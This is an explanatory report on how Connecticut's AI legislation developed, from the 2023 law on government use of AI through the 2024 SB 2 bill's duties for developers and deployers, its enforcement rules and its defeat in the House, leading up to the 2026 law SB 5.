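# How Connecticut came to pass its AI law, SB 5, after the failures of 2024 and 2025

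## How Connecticut passes a law, and its first AI law in 2023

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), now Public Act 26-15, is a 2026 law that sets artificial intelligence rules for private companies, including makers of companion chatbots and employers that use software in hiring. It was state senator James Maroney's third attempt at such a law. The Senate passed his bills in 2024 and 2025, but both died without a House vote after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto them. SB 5 passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17, and Lamont signed it.

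By then the governor's tone had changed. The day after the 2026 session closed, Lamont cited the AI bills while congratulating lawmakers, as Eng reported in *‘Job Well Done’* (2026).

The failed bills of 2024 and 2025, both numbered SB 2, each cleared committee and the Senate but ran out of time in the House. Neither lost a floor vote. Bills commonly fail this way in Connecticut because of how the legislature works.

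### Two chambers and a fixed deadline

The General Assembly, Connecticut's legislature, has a Senate of 36 members and a House of Representatives of 151, according to Ballotpedia's *Connecticut General Assembly*. Democrats held majorities in both chambers from 2023 to 2026, and Governor Lamont is also a Democrat. Senate Republicans voted as a bloc against the 2024 bill but were too few to stop it, so the governor's opposition mattered more.

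Bills go first to joint committees, where senators and representatives sit and vote together. Maroney's AI bills began in the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote Tally Sheet* (2025) for the 2025 bill lists committee members from both chambers on a single roll. Because the committee serves both chambers, a bill that passes the Senate can go straight onto the House calendar, the list of bills ready for debate. LegiScan's *CT SB01103* (2023) shows that the 2023 AI bill went from Senate passage to the House calendar in a day.

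Once a bill is on the calendar, someone still has to call it, meaning bring it to the floor for debate and a vote. In the House, the speaker decides whether to do this. Under the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *Connecticut Constitution*, each chamber makes its own rules and the House elects its own speaker. The speaker can kill a bill without rounding up votes against it, by leaving it on the calendar until the session ends. The 2024 bill died this way, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) from the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), the state's main business lobby.

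Connecticut's constitution sets when each regular legislative session starts and when it must end, according to the General Assembly's *Session Scheduling Rules*. In odd-numbered years, the legislature meets from early January and must adjourn by the first Wednesday after the first Monday in June. In even-numbered years, it meets from early February and must adjourn by the first Wednesday after the first Monday in May. Maroney therefore had 13 weeks in 2024, 21 in 2025 and 13 in 2026.

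Lawmakers have more time for bills in the longer session, but the difference is smaller than the calendar suggests because they must also write the two-year budget then. According to Hartford Business Journal's *CT's legislative session in numbers* (2026), 218 bills passed both chambers in 2025 and the same number did in 2026. The constitution limits even-year sessions to financial matters, bills raised by committees, and emergencies that the leaders of both chambers certify in writing. AI regulation is neither a financial matter nor an emergency, so a sponsor with a committee's support has an advantage in those years.

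Near the deadline, a minority that cannot win a vote can still bargain by threatening to use up the hours that other bills need. Many bills "died from inaction" at midnight on June 4, 2025, the last day of that year's session (Connecticut Public, 2025). Republicans had threatened to filibuster until time ran out unless a bill on local referendums got a vote. The next day, Connecticut Public (2025) reported that labor lobbyists were furious at the prospect that Democrats would bring that bill to a vote as part of a deal to keep things moving. A speaker who allows a long debate on a bill that the governor has promised to veto risks losing other bills.

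### What it takes to override a veto

The legislature can enact a bill over the governor's veto by "at least a two-thirds vote of the members of each house", according to the constitutional text in Counsel Stack's *Connecticut Constitution*. In a 2017 opinion, transcribed in Ezel's *CT Formal Opinion 2017-01* (2017), then Attorney General George Jepsen concluded that the state's supermajority rules count only legislators present and voting when they require a vote "of each house", but count the whole membership when they refer to the "members" of each house. He listed the veto clause among the rules that count the whole membership. The opinion is good evidence for this reading but not a ruling on it, because Jepsen was asked about legal settlements and mentioned the veto only as a comparison.

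A two-thirds vote requires 24 of the 36 senators and 101 of the 151 House members. Because the threshold is based on all members, an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

When the 2024 bill came up, Democrats had 24 senators, exactly enough to override a veto. In the House they had 98 members, according to Ballotpedia's *Connecticut House of Representatives*, which left them three votes short even if all of them voted to override. The November 2024 election gave them enough votes on paper. They won at least 102 House seats and 25 Senate seats, the first veto-proof majority of Lamont's time in office, as Craven reported in *Despite national losses, Democrats gain veto-proof majority in Connecticut* (2024).

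Democrats had one seat to spare in each chamber, so two of them siding with the governor in either one would defeat an override unless Republicans made up the difference. House Speaker Matt Ritter told Craven that on any given bill "you're going to have defectors". Lamont doubted that the new numbers would change anything, pointing to the sizeable group of moderates in both chambers.

If the governor vetoes a bill after adjournment, the secretary of the state calls the legislature back to consider an override in a separate sitting of at most three days, with no other business allowed. Maroney's failed bills never reached this stage, because a governor can only veto a bill that both chambers have passed. The 2026 votes, 32 in the Senate and 131 in the House, were far above both thresholds.

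### The main actors

Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, is the Senate chair of the General Law Committee and led the push for every bill in this account. Lamont, governor since 2019, has a reputation as a fiscal conservative and was turning to a campaign for a third term as the 2026 session ended, according to WTIC News' *Lamont deems legislative session a success as campaign looms* (2026). Ritter, a Democrat from Hartford, controls what reaches the House floor.

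Martin Looney of New Haven is the Senate's president pro tempore, its top leader, and Bob Duff of Norwalk is the majority leader. They often speak jointly, as in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senators Looney and Duff Release Statement on Governor’s Veto of HB 5002* (2025), their statement against Lamont's veto of a housing bill. William Tong is the attorney general, whose office would enforce Maroney's rules against companies.

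### The vocabulary of the bills

Five terms recur in the bills. Suppose a hospital buys a program that ranks job applicants. The company that built the program is the *developer*, and the hospital that uses it is the *deployer*. Choosing whom to hire is a *consequential decision*, one that significantly affects a person's access to something important, such as a job, a loan, a home, schooling or health care. The program is a *high-risk AI system* if it makes that decision or is a substantial factor in it. If it ranks older applicants lower because of their age, without good reason, the result is *algorithmic discrimination*.

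Small differences in the wording of these definitions could determine whether the law covers software that only advises people. In the version of the 2024 bill that passed the Senate, as CBIA quoted it, a system was high-risk if it was "a substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Chen (2024), an analyst for the General Assembly, instead used the phrase "a controlling factor" when defining the term for legislators. If a manager at the hospital reads the program's ranking and then makes up her own mind, the ranking is quite possibly a substantial factor in her choice, but hardly a controlling one.

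The list of consequential decisions also changed, and CBIA complained that amendments had revised it several times. By the time the 2024 bill passed the Senate, the list covered parole and sentencing, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

The definition of algorithmic discrimination narrowed between the 2024 and 2025 bills. The committee's text of the 2024 bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered any condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk" of "unjustified" differential treatment or impact. Under that definition, a company could have been in trouble for raising the risk before anyone was harmed, and the standard of justification might have gone beyond existing civil rights law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning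 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered only a use of AI that "results in" differential treatment or impact that was already "unlawful".

### The privacy law of 2022

Before turning to AI, Maroney led a bipartisan effort that passed a Connecticut consumer data privacy law in 2022, when Congress had not passed one. The law applies to businesses that decide why and how to process people's personal data. According to the legislature's Office of Legislative Research (OLR, 2023), their main duties are to limit the data they collect and keep it secure.

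Companies had not welcomed the privacy law at first. Industry groups disliked the idea of each state writing its own privacy rules, and merchants feared liability for mistakes by their web designers or payment processors, according to the news site CT Mirror. Maroney negotiated with them, and CBIA later described the work on the law as a "multi-year effort". He had some reason to expect that an AI bill would also meet opposition at first and win agreement after enough talks.

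### SB 1103, the law for government alone

The first AI bill, SB 1103 of 2023, covered the state's own use of the technology. A 2022 study by the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information and a media-law clinic at Yale Law School had found that state agencies relied on algorithms without telling the public how they used them or whether anyone had checked them. In Route Fifty's *Governor Paves the Way for an 'AI Bill of Rights'*, Kelsey Eberly of the clinic gave examples of these uses: assigning seats at magnet schools, ranking job applications, and choosing which families receive child-welfare visits.

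The state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities also warned about policing, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Leads Passage of Bill That Regulates Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It warned that a program that learns from past crime figures leads police to send more officers to neighborhoods they have already patrolled too heavily. The officers make more arrests there, which then seem to confirm the program's prediction. The release of ChatGPT also made AI an urgent subject for Maroney, who had meant to get to it eventually.

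The original proposal was more ambitious than the final law. As Mahdavi and Ferguson recount in *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI* (2023), it would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence, an advisory board, and two posts, one to write the state's AI procedures and the other to keep an inventory. A Senate amendment removed the board and the two posts and gave their work to existing departments. It also extended the rules to the courts. The Senate Democrats' press release on the day of the vote still listed the office and both officials, none of which is in the law.

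What remained, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), is a short set of duties:

- The Department of Administrative Services must publish a yearly inventory of every AI system in state agencies, starting by December 31, 2023. Each entry names the system and its vendor, describes what it does, and records whether the agency used it to "independently make, inform or materially support" a decision and whether an impact assessment came first.
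- The Office of Policy and Management, the governor's budget and planning agency, had to write policies on buying, using and checking AI by February 1, 2024.
- From that date no agency may put an AI system into use without an impact assessment, a review meant to ensure that the system will not discriminate unlawfully. If the agency's head concludes that it will, the agency may not use it.
- The Judicial Department has parallel duties for the courts.
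- Companies that contract with state agencies must promise to comply with the 2022 privacy law where it applies to them.

The act became Public Act 23-16, and hardly anyone voted against it. The General Law Committee approved it 23–0 in March 2023. The Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for cost, approved it 45–8 on May 8. Three days later the Senate adopted its amendment, which took out the new posts, and passed the bill 36–0. The House passed it 149–0 on May 30, with two members absent, and Lamont signed it on June 7. The only no votes came before the new posts were removed, which suggests that cost was the objection, though those eight members may have had other reasons.

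Businesses left the bill alone, and they had little reason to oppose it. Its duties fell on agencies and courts. No company had to test a product, file a report or answer to the attorney general, and the contract clause only repeated obligations that a company already had. The act sets no fines, and the head of the agency that wants to use a system decides whether it discriminates. Lamont's administration supported the bill even though its own departments would do the work. The Connecticut branch of the American Civil Liberties Union also supported it.

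The job-search firm Indeed, whose algorithms match applicants with employers, urged lawmakers to concentrate on systems that make a final decision with no human involved, CT Mirror reported. How much a program must contribute to a decision before the law applies would matter later, but it did not affect Indeed as long as the rules bound only the state.

The inventory that the act produced shows how much that question matters when organizations classify their own software. The Connecticut Department of Administrative Services' *AI Inventory* lists 28 systems, all marked "yes" for the impact assessment. Only one, the cybersecurity product CrowdStrike, is marked "yes" for decision-making. Those marked "no" include a program that scores pupils' written test answers, a Labor Department tool that looks through data for possible unemployment claims, and a tool that searches claims sent to the state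 treasurer for signs of fraud. People make the final decision in at least some of these cases, and teachers can override the test scores. But the act's wording also covers systems that merely "inform" a decision, and a fraud score seems to do at least that.

None of the 28 assigns magnet-school places or picks families for child-welfare visits, either. Agencies may have stopped using such tools, or they may count them as ordinary software, since the Senate amendment changed the subject of the law from "automated systems" to "artificial intelligence".

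### The working group and the rules it could not agree on

SB 1103 put off the harder question of how to regulate AI in private companies. It set up a 21-member working group to recommend an approach by February 1, 2024. The group was to start from the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a set of non-binding principles published in 2022. Maroney thought the state should act soon. He told CT Mirror in May 2023 that opponents would call AI too new to regulate, then call it too established a few years later.

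Ten of the group's 21 members could vote. The act reserved four of those ten seats for industry: one for companies that develop AI, one for companies that use it, and two for trade associations, one for developers and one for users. The other six went to two academics, two members of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering and two appointees of the General Law chairs. The act set aside no voting seats for consumer groups, labor or civil rights organizations. The 11 non-voting members were officials, including Maroney, even though he was one of the group's three chairs.

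Decisions required a majority of the voting members present, which meant six votes when all ten attended. If the four industry members all opposed a proposal, it could pass only if the other six all supported it.

The group held seven meetings, heard more than 20 speakers and produced a 255-page report, CT Mirror (2024) reported. Its recommendations covered government use of AI, training for workers and businesses, and regulation. The group called for action against AI-made fakes in elections and sexually explicit fakes of real people. It also recommended a permanent advisory committee and a single office within the state's economic development department that AI businesses could turn to. On training, it proposed online courses, certificate programs and more computing power for researchers and companies.

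Later bills kept those ideas. The 2024 bill included a "Connecticut Citizens AI Academy" to teach residents how to use AI. Two years later, the committee version of SB 5 included an AI academy, a technology advisory board and another working group (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

The group agreed on less about private companies. It recommended that state law align with international standards, especially the European Union's AI Act, and that the creators and distributors of AI models be held responsible for the content those models produce. It wanted exemptions for scientific research in the public interest and possibly for open-source models that met transparency requirements. It could not settle what duties developers and deployers would have in practice. CBIA made this point in March, in *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024), and again in May.

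CBIA was lobbying against those duties and had good reason to stress the split. But it accepted that the group had agreed on election fakes, explicit fakes and workforce training, and said the dispute was over definitions, regulations and reporting requirements. That fits the recommendations, which contain a good deal about principles and exemptions but little about who must file what with whom.

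Before the report came out, Maroney described a fairly light system in Hartford Business Journal's *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*. Companies would certify for themselves that they had tested their AI, without registering or reporting anything, and the attorney general would enforce the rules. On the first day of the 2024 session, he and 21 other senators proposed a bill that included many of the recommendations the group had agreed on. Its first seven sections contained the rules for private companies on which the group had failed to agree.

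## What the 2024 bill would have required of AI companies

The 2024 bill went through three versions. The General Law Committee approved the first on March 12, and the Senate amended it on April 17 and again on April 24, the day it passed the bill, according to the Connecticut General Assembly. All three versions were based on the idea that a company that builds or uses AI for important decisions about people should check the system for discrimination, record what it finds, and tell the people affected. Colorado wrote the same idea into law that year.

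| | Committee version, March 12 | Version the Senate passed, April 24 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Built or marketed to make or control a consequential decision | Makes such a decision, or could change its outcome, when in use |
| Rights after a refusal | None | Explanation, correction and appeal |
| Small companies | No exemption | Partial exemption below 50 employees |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and two other agencies | Attorney general alone |
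| Main duties begin | July 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 |

The disputed rules for companies were in sections 1 to 7.

### Which systems were high-risk

Most of the duties would have applied only to high-risk systems. The Connecticut General Assembly committee's text defined a system as high-risk only if a company had "specifically developed and marketed" it, or deliberately modified it, to make a consequential decision or be "a controlling factor" in one.

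In the Senate's version, the maker's purpose no longer mattered. A system was high-risk if, once in use, it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024), a summary written for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), defines a substantial factor as one that assists in making the decision and "is capable of altering the outcome". FPF is a think tank that follows state technology laws.

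Suppose a loan officer pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks which ones to approve. The committee's definition of a high-risk system would not have covered the chatbot, because nobody built or sold it for lending. The Senate's definition probably would have, because the chatbot's advice could change who gets a loan.

The wider test seems to have been added on the last day. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), published two days after the first amendment, still described the test as "a controlling factor".

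The list of consequential decisions got shorter. The committee's version included access to any "essential good or service". The April 17 amendment replaced this with essential utilities, such as electricity, water and internet access, and the final version included neither. The definition quoted in CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) covered "the cost or terms" of a loan or service as well as its denial, so approving a loan at a higher interest rate could also be a consequential decision.

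### The duty of reasonable care

Developers and deployers would both have had to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from risks of algorithmic discrimination that the companies knew about or should have foreseen. The standard comes from negligence law and depends on what a careful company would have done. A lender would not have broken this duty just because its model discriminated in a way nobody could have foreseen, but it could have broken the duty by ignoring a known risk, even before anyone was harmed. A late rewrite removed the duty from the 2025 bill.

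Besides this general duty, the bill set specific tasks for each kind of company. A company that completed them would have gained a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume it had been careful unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

The protected groups in the committee's text included those defined by genetic information, reproductive health and limited English, as well as by race, sex, age, religion and disability. A company could run an AI system solely to test it for bias, or to widen a pool of applicants for diversity, without that use counting as discrimination.

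### What a developer owed its customers

A company that buys an AI system usually cannot see how the developer built it. The bill therefore barred developers from supplying a high-risk system without documents that explained it. Under the committee's text, these had to cover:

- what the system is for, what it produces, and its known limits, including foreseeable risks of discrimination
- the type of data used in training, and how the developer checked that data for bias
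- how the developer tested the system's performance and what it did to reduce the risks
- how a person should use or monitor the system when it contributes to a decision

The bill would also have required developers to give buyers enough information to write an impact assessment. They could have done this with a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, data and test results. Developers could have withheld trade secrets and other confidential information, which could have led to disputes. For example, a lender would want to know which facts about an applicant count most in a score, but a developer might well consider that confidential.

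Each developer also had to post a public statement naming the types of high-risk systems it sold and explaining how it managed the risk of discrimination. If it learned that one of its systems had discriminated, it had 90 days to notify the state and every deployer it knew of. The committee's version required notice even when discrimination was only "reasonably likely" to have happened. The April 17 amendment limited the requirement to actual discrimination, CBIA reported. Developers would not have had to report suspicions, but other buyers of a suspect system might not have been told until the discrimination was confirmed.

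### What a deployer owed the public

Before switching on a system, a deployer would have needed a risk management program that set out how it would find and reduce discrimination, and which staff would do so. The program had to be reasonable given the company's size, the sensitivity of its data and the published guidance. The main guidance was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The April 17 amendment added an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

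The deployer would also have had to write an impact assessment describing the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and performance, and how the company would monitor it. The central part was an analysis of whether using the system created a foreseeable risk of discrimination and what the company had done about it. The committee's text required an assessment at the start and after each major modification, with a lighter review every year. The Senate's version required a full assessment every year, according to Rice. One assessment could cover several similar systems, and one written to comply with another law could count if it was similar enough.

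Before the system contributed to a decision about someone, the deployer would have had to tell that person about the system, including its purpose and how it worked. The Senate's version also required the notice to name the sources of the personal data. If the 2022 privacy law applied to the deployer, the notice would have had to mention the person's right under that law to opt out of profiling for fully automated decisions.

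The Senate added rights, absent from the committee's version, for people who received an unfavorable decision. The company would have had to explain the main reason, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal. A human would have had to review the appeal only where "technically feasible". It is unclear when that exception would have applied, since a person can nearly always reread an application.

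### An example: a refused car loan

Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring model to a finance company with 200 employees, which uses the scores to decide on car loans. The software company trained the model on past loans, and the applicant's ZIP code is one of its inputs. Because neighborhoods differ in their racial makeup, a ZIP code can stand in for race even though the model has no data on race.

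The software company would have had to deal with that easily foreseen risk before the sale. Reasonable care would probably have meant comparing scores for applicants with similar finances in different neighborhoods, then removing the ZIP code or correcting for its effect. The company would also have had to tell the lender about the risk, its tests and its training data.

The lender would have used those documents to write an impact assessment. It would also have needed a risk management program and a public statement about its use of the model. If it retrained the model on its own loan records, it might also have counted as a developer, because the bill's definition included anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" a high-risk system.

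A lender would have had to tell a loan applicant that an AI system would help decide, what the system was for, and where it got her data. If the lender had then refused her because her credit file listed a debt she had already repaid, it would have had to give her the main reason for the refusal, how far the AI contributed, what data it used and where the data came from. She could then have spotted the old debt, sent proof of repayment and appealed. According to Rice, companies would have had 45 days to answer such requests.

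She can find the error in her file herself once she sees the data, but she could not find racial bias that way, because it shows up only when someone compares many applicants. The lender would have had to check for it in a yearly review. Suppose that review showed that the model refused people in mostly Black neighborhoods more often than people elsewhere with the same income and debts. Under the committee's text, the lender would have had 90 days to notify the state. If it also sent the software company a credible report of the problem, that company would have had 90 days to warn the state and its other known customers, which could have protected borrowers at other lenders.

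### Small companies

The committee's version had no exemption based on size, but the Senate's version exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees if they did not train the system on their own data.

Published accounts disagree about how much this exemption covered. CBIA wrote that it would exempt a qualifying employer from all the reporting and notification rules and from enforcement. Rice wrote that it would exempt the employer only from the risk management program and the impact assessment, and that the employer would still have to use reasonable care and provide the consumer notices. Rice's reading is more convincing because Rice goes through the exemption duty by duty and cites the clause.

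CBIA considered the exemption nearly useless. It argued that hiring software would need fine-tuning with an employer's own data, which would disqualify the employer, and that the bill did not define "training". The complaint about the missing definition was fair. But CBIA had described the company in its example as buying software off the shelf and using it "without modification", which would seem to qualify it for the exemption.

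### Enforcement and the 60 days to fix a violation

Under the committee's version, the attorney general, the Department of Consumer Protection, and the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities (the state's civil rights agency) would have enforced the law. The commission could have fined a deployer $3,000 to $7,000 for each failure to use reasonable care.

No version let individuals sue under the new rules, but the committee's version let them complain to the commission. CBIA called this "a back-door private right of action". The April 17 amendment left enforcement of the new rules to the attorney general alone, as in the 2022 privacy law. The commission kept its powers under existing discrimination law, and the bill's presumption of reasonable care did not protect companies under that law.

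The attorney general could have demanded a company's risk policies and impact assessments during an investigation. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2024), which covers the committee's version, estimated that the attorney general's office would need up to seven more staff, at about $0.9 million a year including benefits. Seven people could not have inspected every lender and large employer in the state, so enforcement would have relied on complaints and on what companies reported about themselves.

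At first, the attorney general would have had to notify companies of any violation that could be fixed and give them 60 days to fix it without penalty. In the committee's version, this guarantee would have lasted a year, from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. The Senate's version moved the start of the companies' duties to February 1, 2026, but according to Rice the guarantee still ended on June 30. Companies would have had seven more months to prepare, but the guarantee would have lasted only five months.

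Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*, published on the night of the vote, gave the bill's starting date as July 1, 2025, but that date came from the committee's version. FPF's *Setting the Stage* confirms the later date.

A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found the violation through its own testing, fixed it, and followed the federal framework or a similar one. This would have given companies a reason to look for problems instead of avoiding tests that might expose them to penalties.

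### Chatbots, marked content and general-purpose models

Some rules in Sections 1 to 7 also applied to AI systems that were not high-risk. A company that offered a chatbot to consumers would have had to make sure they knew it was AI, unless this was obvious. Developers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text would have had to mark the output so that software could detect it as synthetic. The committee's version also required deployers to disclose synthetic content, but the Senate removed that requirement on April 17.

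The committee had gone further with general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. From 2026, developers of these models would have had to document training and testing, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a detailed summary of the training content. Many open-source models were exempt. The Senate seems to have dropped these duties, since Rice lists none of them and says that the bill instead set up a working group to recommend rules for such models.

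### Deepfakes and training

Outside the disputed sections, the committee's text would have made it a crime to distribute a realistic AI fake of a person's words or actions to deceive voters and damage a candidate. Parody and fakes with a clear disclaimer were exempt. A first offense would have been a misdemeanor, and a repeat within five years a felony. The final version had stronger penalties for people trying to reach audiences of 10,000 or more, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024).

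The committee's election rule applied for the 90 days before overseas ballots became available. Read literally, it would have expired weeks before election day, when a convincing fake might do the most damage.

The bill would also have made it a crime to share fake sexual images of real people. Under the committee's text, the image had to be "virtually indistinguishable" from a real one, and the person shown must not have consented and must have suffered harm. Sending such an image to one person would have been a misdemeanor, and spreading it to several people online would have been a felony. The website or phone company that carried the image would not have been liable.

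The bill's training measures were modest. Charter Oak State College would have hosted the Connecticut Citizens Academy, with online courses on using AI responsibly and certificates for people who finished them. The state's Office of Fiscal Analysis estimated that the academy would cost about $50,000 a year. Community colleges would have offered certificates in writing instructions for AI systems and in using AI to run or market a small business. The state would have offered its employees AI training every year, and its workforce office would have added AI to its job-training programs.

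### What the duty added to discrimination law

Civil rights law still applies when a company uses software to discriminate. After the Senate vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Speaker Ritter that existing laws "already cover many AI activities", according to CBIA. In lending, for example, federal law already forbids discrimination and entitles rejected borrowers to the reasons, so the bill's explanation rule would have added mainly details about the AI and its data. The rule would have been a bigger change for employers, who seldom have to tell rejected applicants anything.

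The duty of care was a larger addition. Discrimination cases usually begin when someone suspects unfair treatment, but a person scored by a computer has little basis for suspicion. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a nonprofit that works on digital civil rights, told the General Law Committee that companies and agencies increasingly use such tools for decisions that "dramatically impact" consumers and workers. Supporters wanted companies to find hidden bias before it harmed people. "We have biases built into our society, and AI picks up on it," said Senator Gary Winfield, as Connecticut Public reported. The bill also placed a duty on developers, whereas civil rights law mostly concerns the employer or lender that makes the decision.

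The duty of care covered only discrimination, so it fit some of the harms that supporters described less well. Senator Saud Anwar, a physician, pointed to insurers whose algorithms reject medical claims within a second. Such a refusal can be wrong without being discriminatory. The rights to an explanation and an appeal would have been more useful to those patients.

Critics called the rules vague and expensive. Their vagueness complaint was stronger against the definitions that decided whom the bill covered than against "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard that came with a list of tasks. A company might not know, for example, whether a program that sorts résumés was "capable of altering the outcome" and therefore covered.

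The complaint about cost was plausible, although CBIA gave no estimate. An employer that used AI to screen 500 applicants for one job would have had to give the 499 it rejected an explanation, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. Software could have written most of the explanations, but people would have had to handle many of the appeals.

The supporters' case also had a weak point, because each company would have decided for itself whether its software was high-risk. State agencies had just made a similar judgment under the 2023 law and had marked only one of their 28 AI systems as involved in decisions.

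## How the 2024 bill passed the Senate and died in the House

The General Law Committee approved the 2024 bill 22–0 on March 12, with all eight Republican members voting yes, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). Six weeks later, all 12 Republican senators opposed the bill, and two weeks after that it died in the House without a vote.

At the bill's public hearing on February 29, Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, a technology trade group, asked lawmakers to postpone sections 1 to 7, the rules for private companies, until the next session. Gilrein had sat on the state's AI working group and wanted federal work on AI standards to come first, CBIA reported. The Department of Economic and Community Development, part of Lamont's administration, also opposed the bill at a hearing, warning that some of the rules could hinder early-stage businesses (Lazzaro, 2024, *Connecticut swings big on AI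 regulation—and strikes out*).

State Representative David Rutigliano, a leading Republican on the committee, voted yes in March but in April was still in talks to redraft the bill. "You can't squash innovation and scare these companies from Connecticut," he said in Government Technology's *Fight Over AI Regulation Continues in Connecticut*. Other Republicans may also have voted yes just to keep the talks going.

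### Ritter's warning and Maroney's offer

On April 17 the Senate adopted a first set of changes and sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee. The next day Speaker Ritter made clear that the House was unlikely to vote on it unless Maroney won over the Lamont administration, CT Mirror reported. The administration was concerned about the first seven sections. Ritter's condition gave the governor a say that he would normally have only after both chambers passed the bill.

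Maroney made his offer on April 22, at a press conference with Looney, Duff and several business leaders. He had removed section 4, which set copyright and disclosure rules for developers of general-purpose models. Courts had not yet settled how copyright law applies to AI, and Maroney said the section's critics were right that it "may be too soon". The section had also caused "the most angst" among the large companies he had spoken to. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 29–6 the same day.

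The offer did not satisfy Lamont. His spokeswoman, Julia Bergman, said he supported more disclosure of AI in elections and stronger rules on intimate images, but remained concerned that AI was "a fast moving space" and that the state should not "stymie innovation". She also pointed out that discrimination in housing, employment and banking was already illegal, whether or not a company used AI. Lamont hoped federal regulators or a group of states would deal with AI more broadly.

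Maroney's concession helped large AI developers more than it helped the governor. Even without section 4, the bill would have made Connecticut the first state to impose the remaining rules on private companies. The final draft was also stricter in one respect, because its definition of a high-risk system covered more software than the definition in the committee's draft.

Maroney also faced pressure from some advocates who thought the bill had become too weak. They wanted him to restore a requirement that companies tell consumers more before using AI to make decisions about them, according to Newsday (2024). Dropping all seven sections might have satisfied Lamont, but it would have left a bill mostly about deepfakes and training.

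### The Senate vote

The Senate passed the bill on April 24, two days after Maroney's offer and two weeks before the session's deadline. All 24 Democrats voted for it and all 12 Republicans voted against it. Looney and Duff had numbered the bill SB 2 to mark it as a priority for Senate Democrats. The CT Mirror called the vote a surprise and an "unusually public break" with a Democratic governor.

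Those 24 votes were exactly the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The bill reached the House calendar on April 25, but the House never voted on it.

It is hard to say how the House would have voted. LegiScan lists 71 Democratic sponsors across the two chambers. At most 24 were senators, so at least 47 were House members, nearly half of the House's 98 Democrats but well short of the 76 votes needed for a majority of the full House.

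Most of the Republican objections in the debate were about haste. Stephen Harding, the Senate minority leader, said his colleagues were being rushed into voting on the most complicated bill of the session, and he feared "unintended consequences". ArcaMax's *Connecticut Senate approves bill to regulate artificial intelligence and criminalize 'deepfake' pornography* reported that Lisa Seminara of Avon asked, "Is this being hastily done?" Tony Hwang of Fairfield, who had served on the working group, said he wanted to support the bill but was not sure how it would affect people. He contrasted it with the state's privacy law, which had taken several years and had included objectors in the discussions.

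The complaint about haste was reasonable, because senators adopted the last amendment on the day of the vote and it seems to have changed which systems counted as high-risk. Looney accepted that the text was unfinished and told the Senate there would be "refinements" and "alterations". Saud Anwar, a Democratic senator and physician, replied that waiting also did harm, and cited insurers' automated refusals of medical claims. He said failing to pass a bill on AI "would be malpractice". His example was a good reason to act soon, but it did not show that this bill was ready.

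John Kissel of Enfield objected to the whole idea, saying the bill would create a "nanny state" that questioned all businesses with 50 or more employees about their software and made them report to the government. "We're just talking about computer programs," he said, and he called on Lamont to veto the bill. Kissel exaggerated its requirements. Most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, and a company had to notify the state only if it found discrimination.

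Gary Winfield, a Democrat from New Haven, gave the main reply to the idea that these were just computer programs when he said that AI picks up the biases already present in society. Maroney later gave an example from hiring (Connecticut Public, 2025). He said a hiring program did not recommend women to Amazon because most of the company's technologists were men, and the program predicted that it wanted to hire men.

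### The split in industry

Microsoft and IBM supported the bill. On the day of the vote, Maroney said Google had moved from opposing it to being neutral. The removal of section 4, which he had announced two days earlier, may explain the change.

Some smaller companies also supported the bill. Matthew Wallace, who ran the Connecticut training company VRSim, said at the press conference that businesses liked certainty and that the bill would "foster growth, not inhibit it". Looney agreed that stable rules would be better for business than none.

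The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade group with about 1,300 member companies, campaigned hardest against the bill. Its vice president Doug Johnson said that 80% of the members were small or medium-sized, and that AI rules had to work for startups as well as multinationals. He wanted Congress to write those rules. Removing section 4 did not change his view, because the bill would still have been a single state's law.

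The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) had spent about $269,000 on lobbying at the Connecticut Capitol since 2021, according to Government Technology. Some of that money probably went to other issues, since Maroney's first AI bill dates from 2023. CTA also ranks states in its State Innovation Scorecard. In an April 22 statement, it warned that states with "a similarly broad and complex approach" to AI would score lower in the 2025 edition (Consumer Technology Association, 2024). A lower ranking would have been bad publicity for a governor trying to attract technology companies.

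Maroney dismissed the call for federal rules. "Saying you want Congress to make regulations is saying you want no regulation," he said. Looney compared waiting for Congress to expecting a huge stone formation to get up and dance. Connecticut had passed a general data privacy law two years earlier, and Congress still had not.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote to Ritter on April 30 and copied Lamont. Its *U.S. Chamber Letter to Speaker Ritter on SB 2* (2024) asked the House not to take up the bill that term. The Chamber wrote that many small businesses worried about the legal costs of differing state laws, and that a significant number were already avoiding AI because of legal concerns. Ritter did what the Chamber asked, but the letter probably made little difference, because he had set his own condition almost two weeks earlier.

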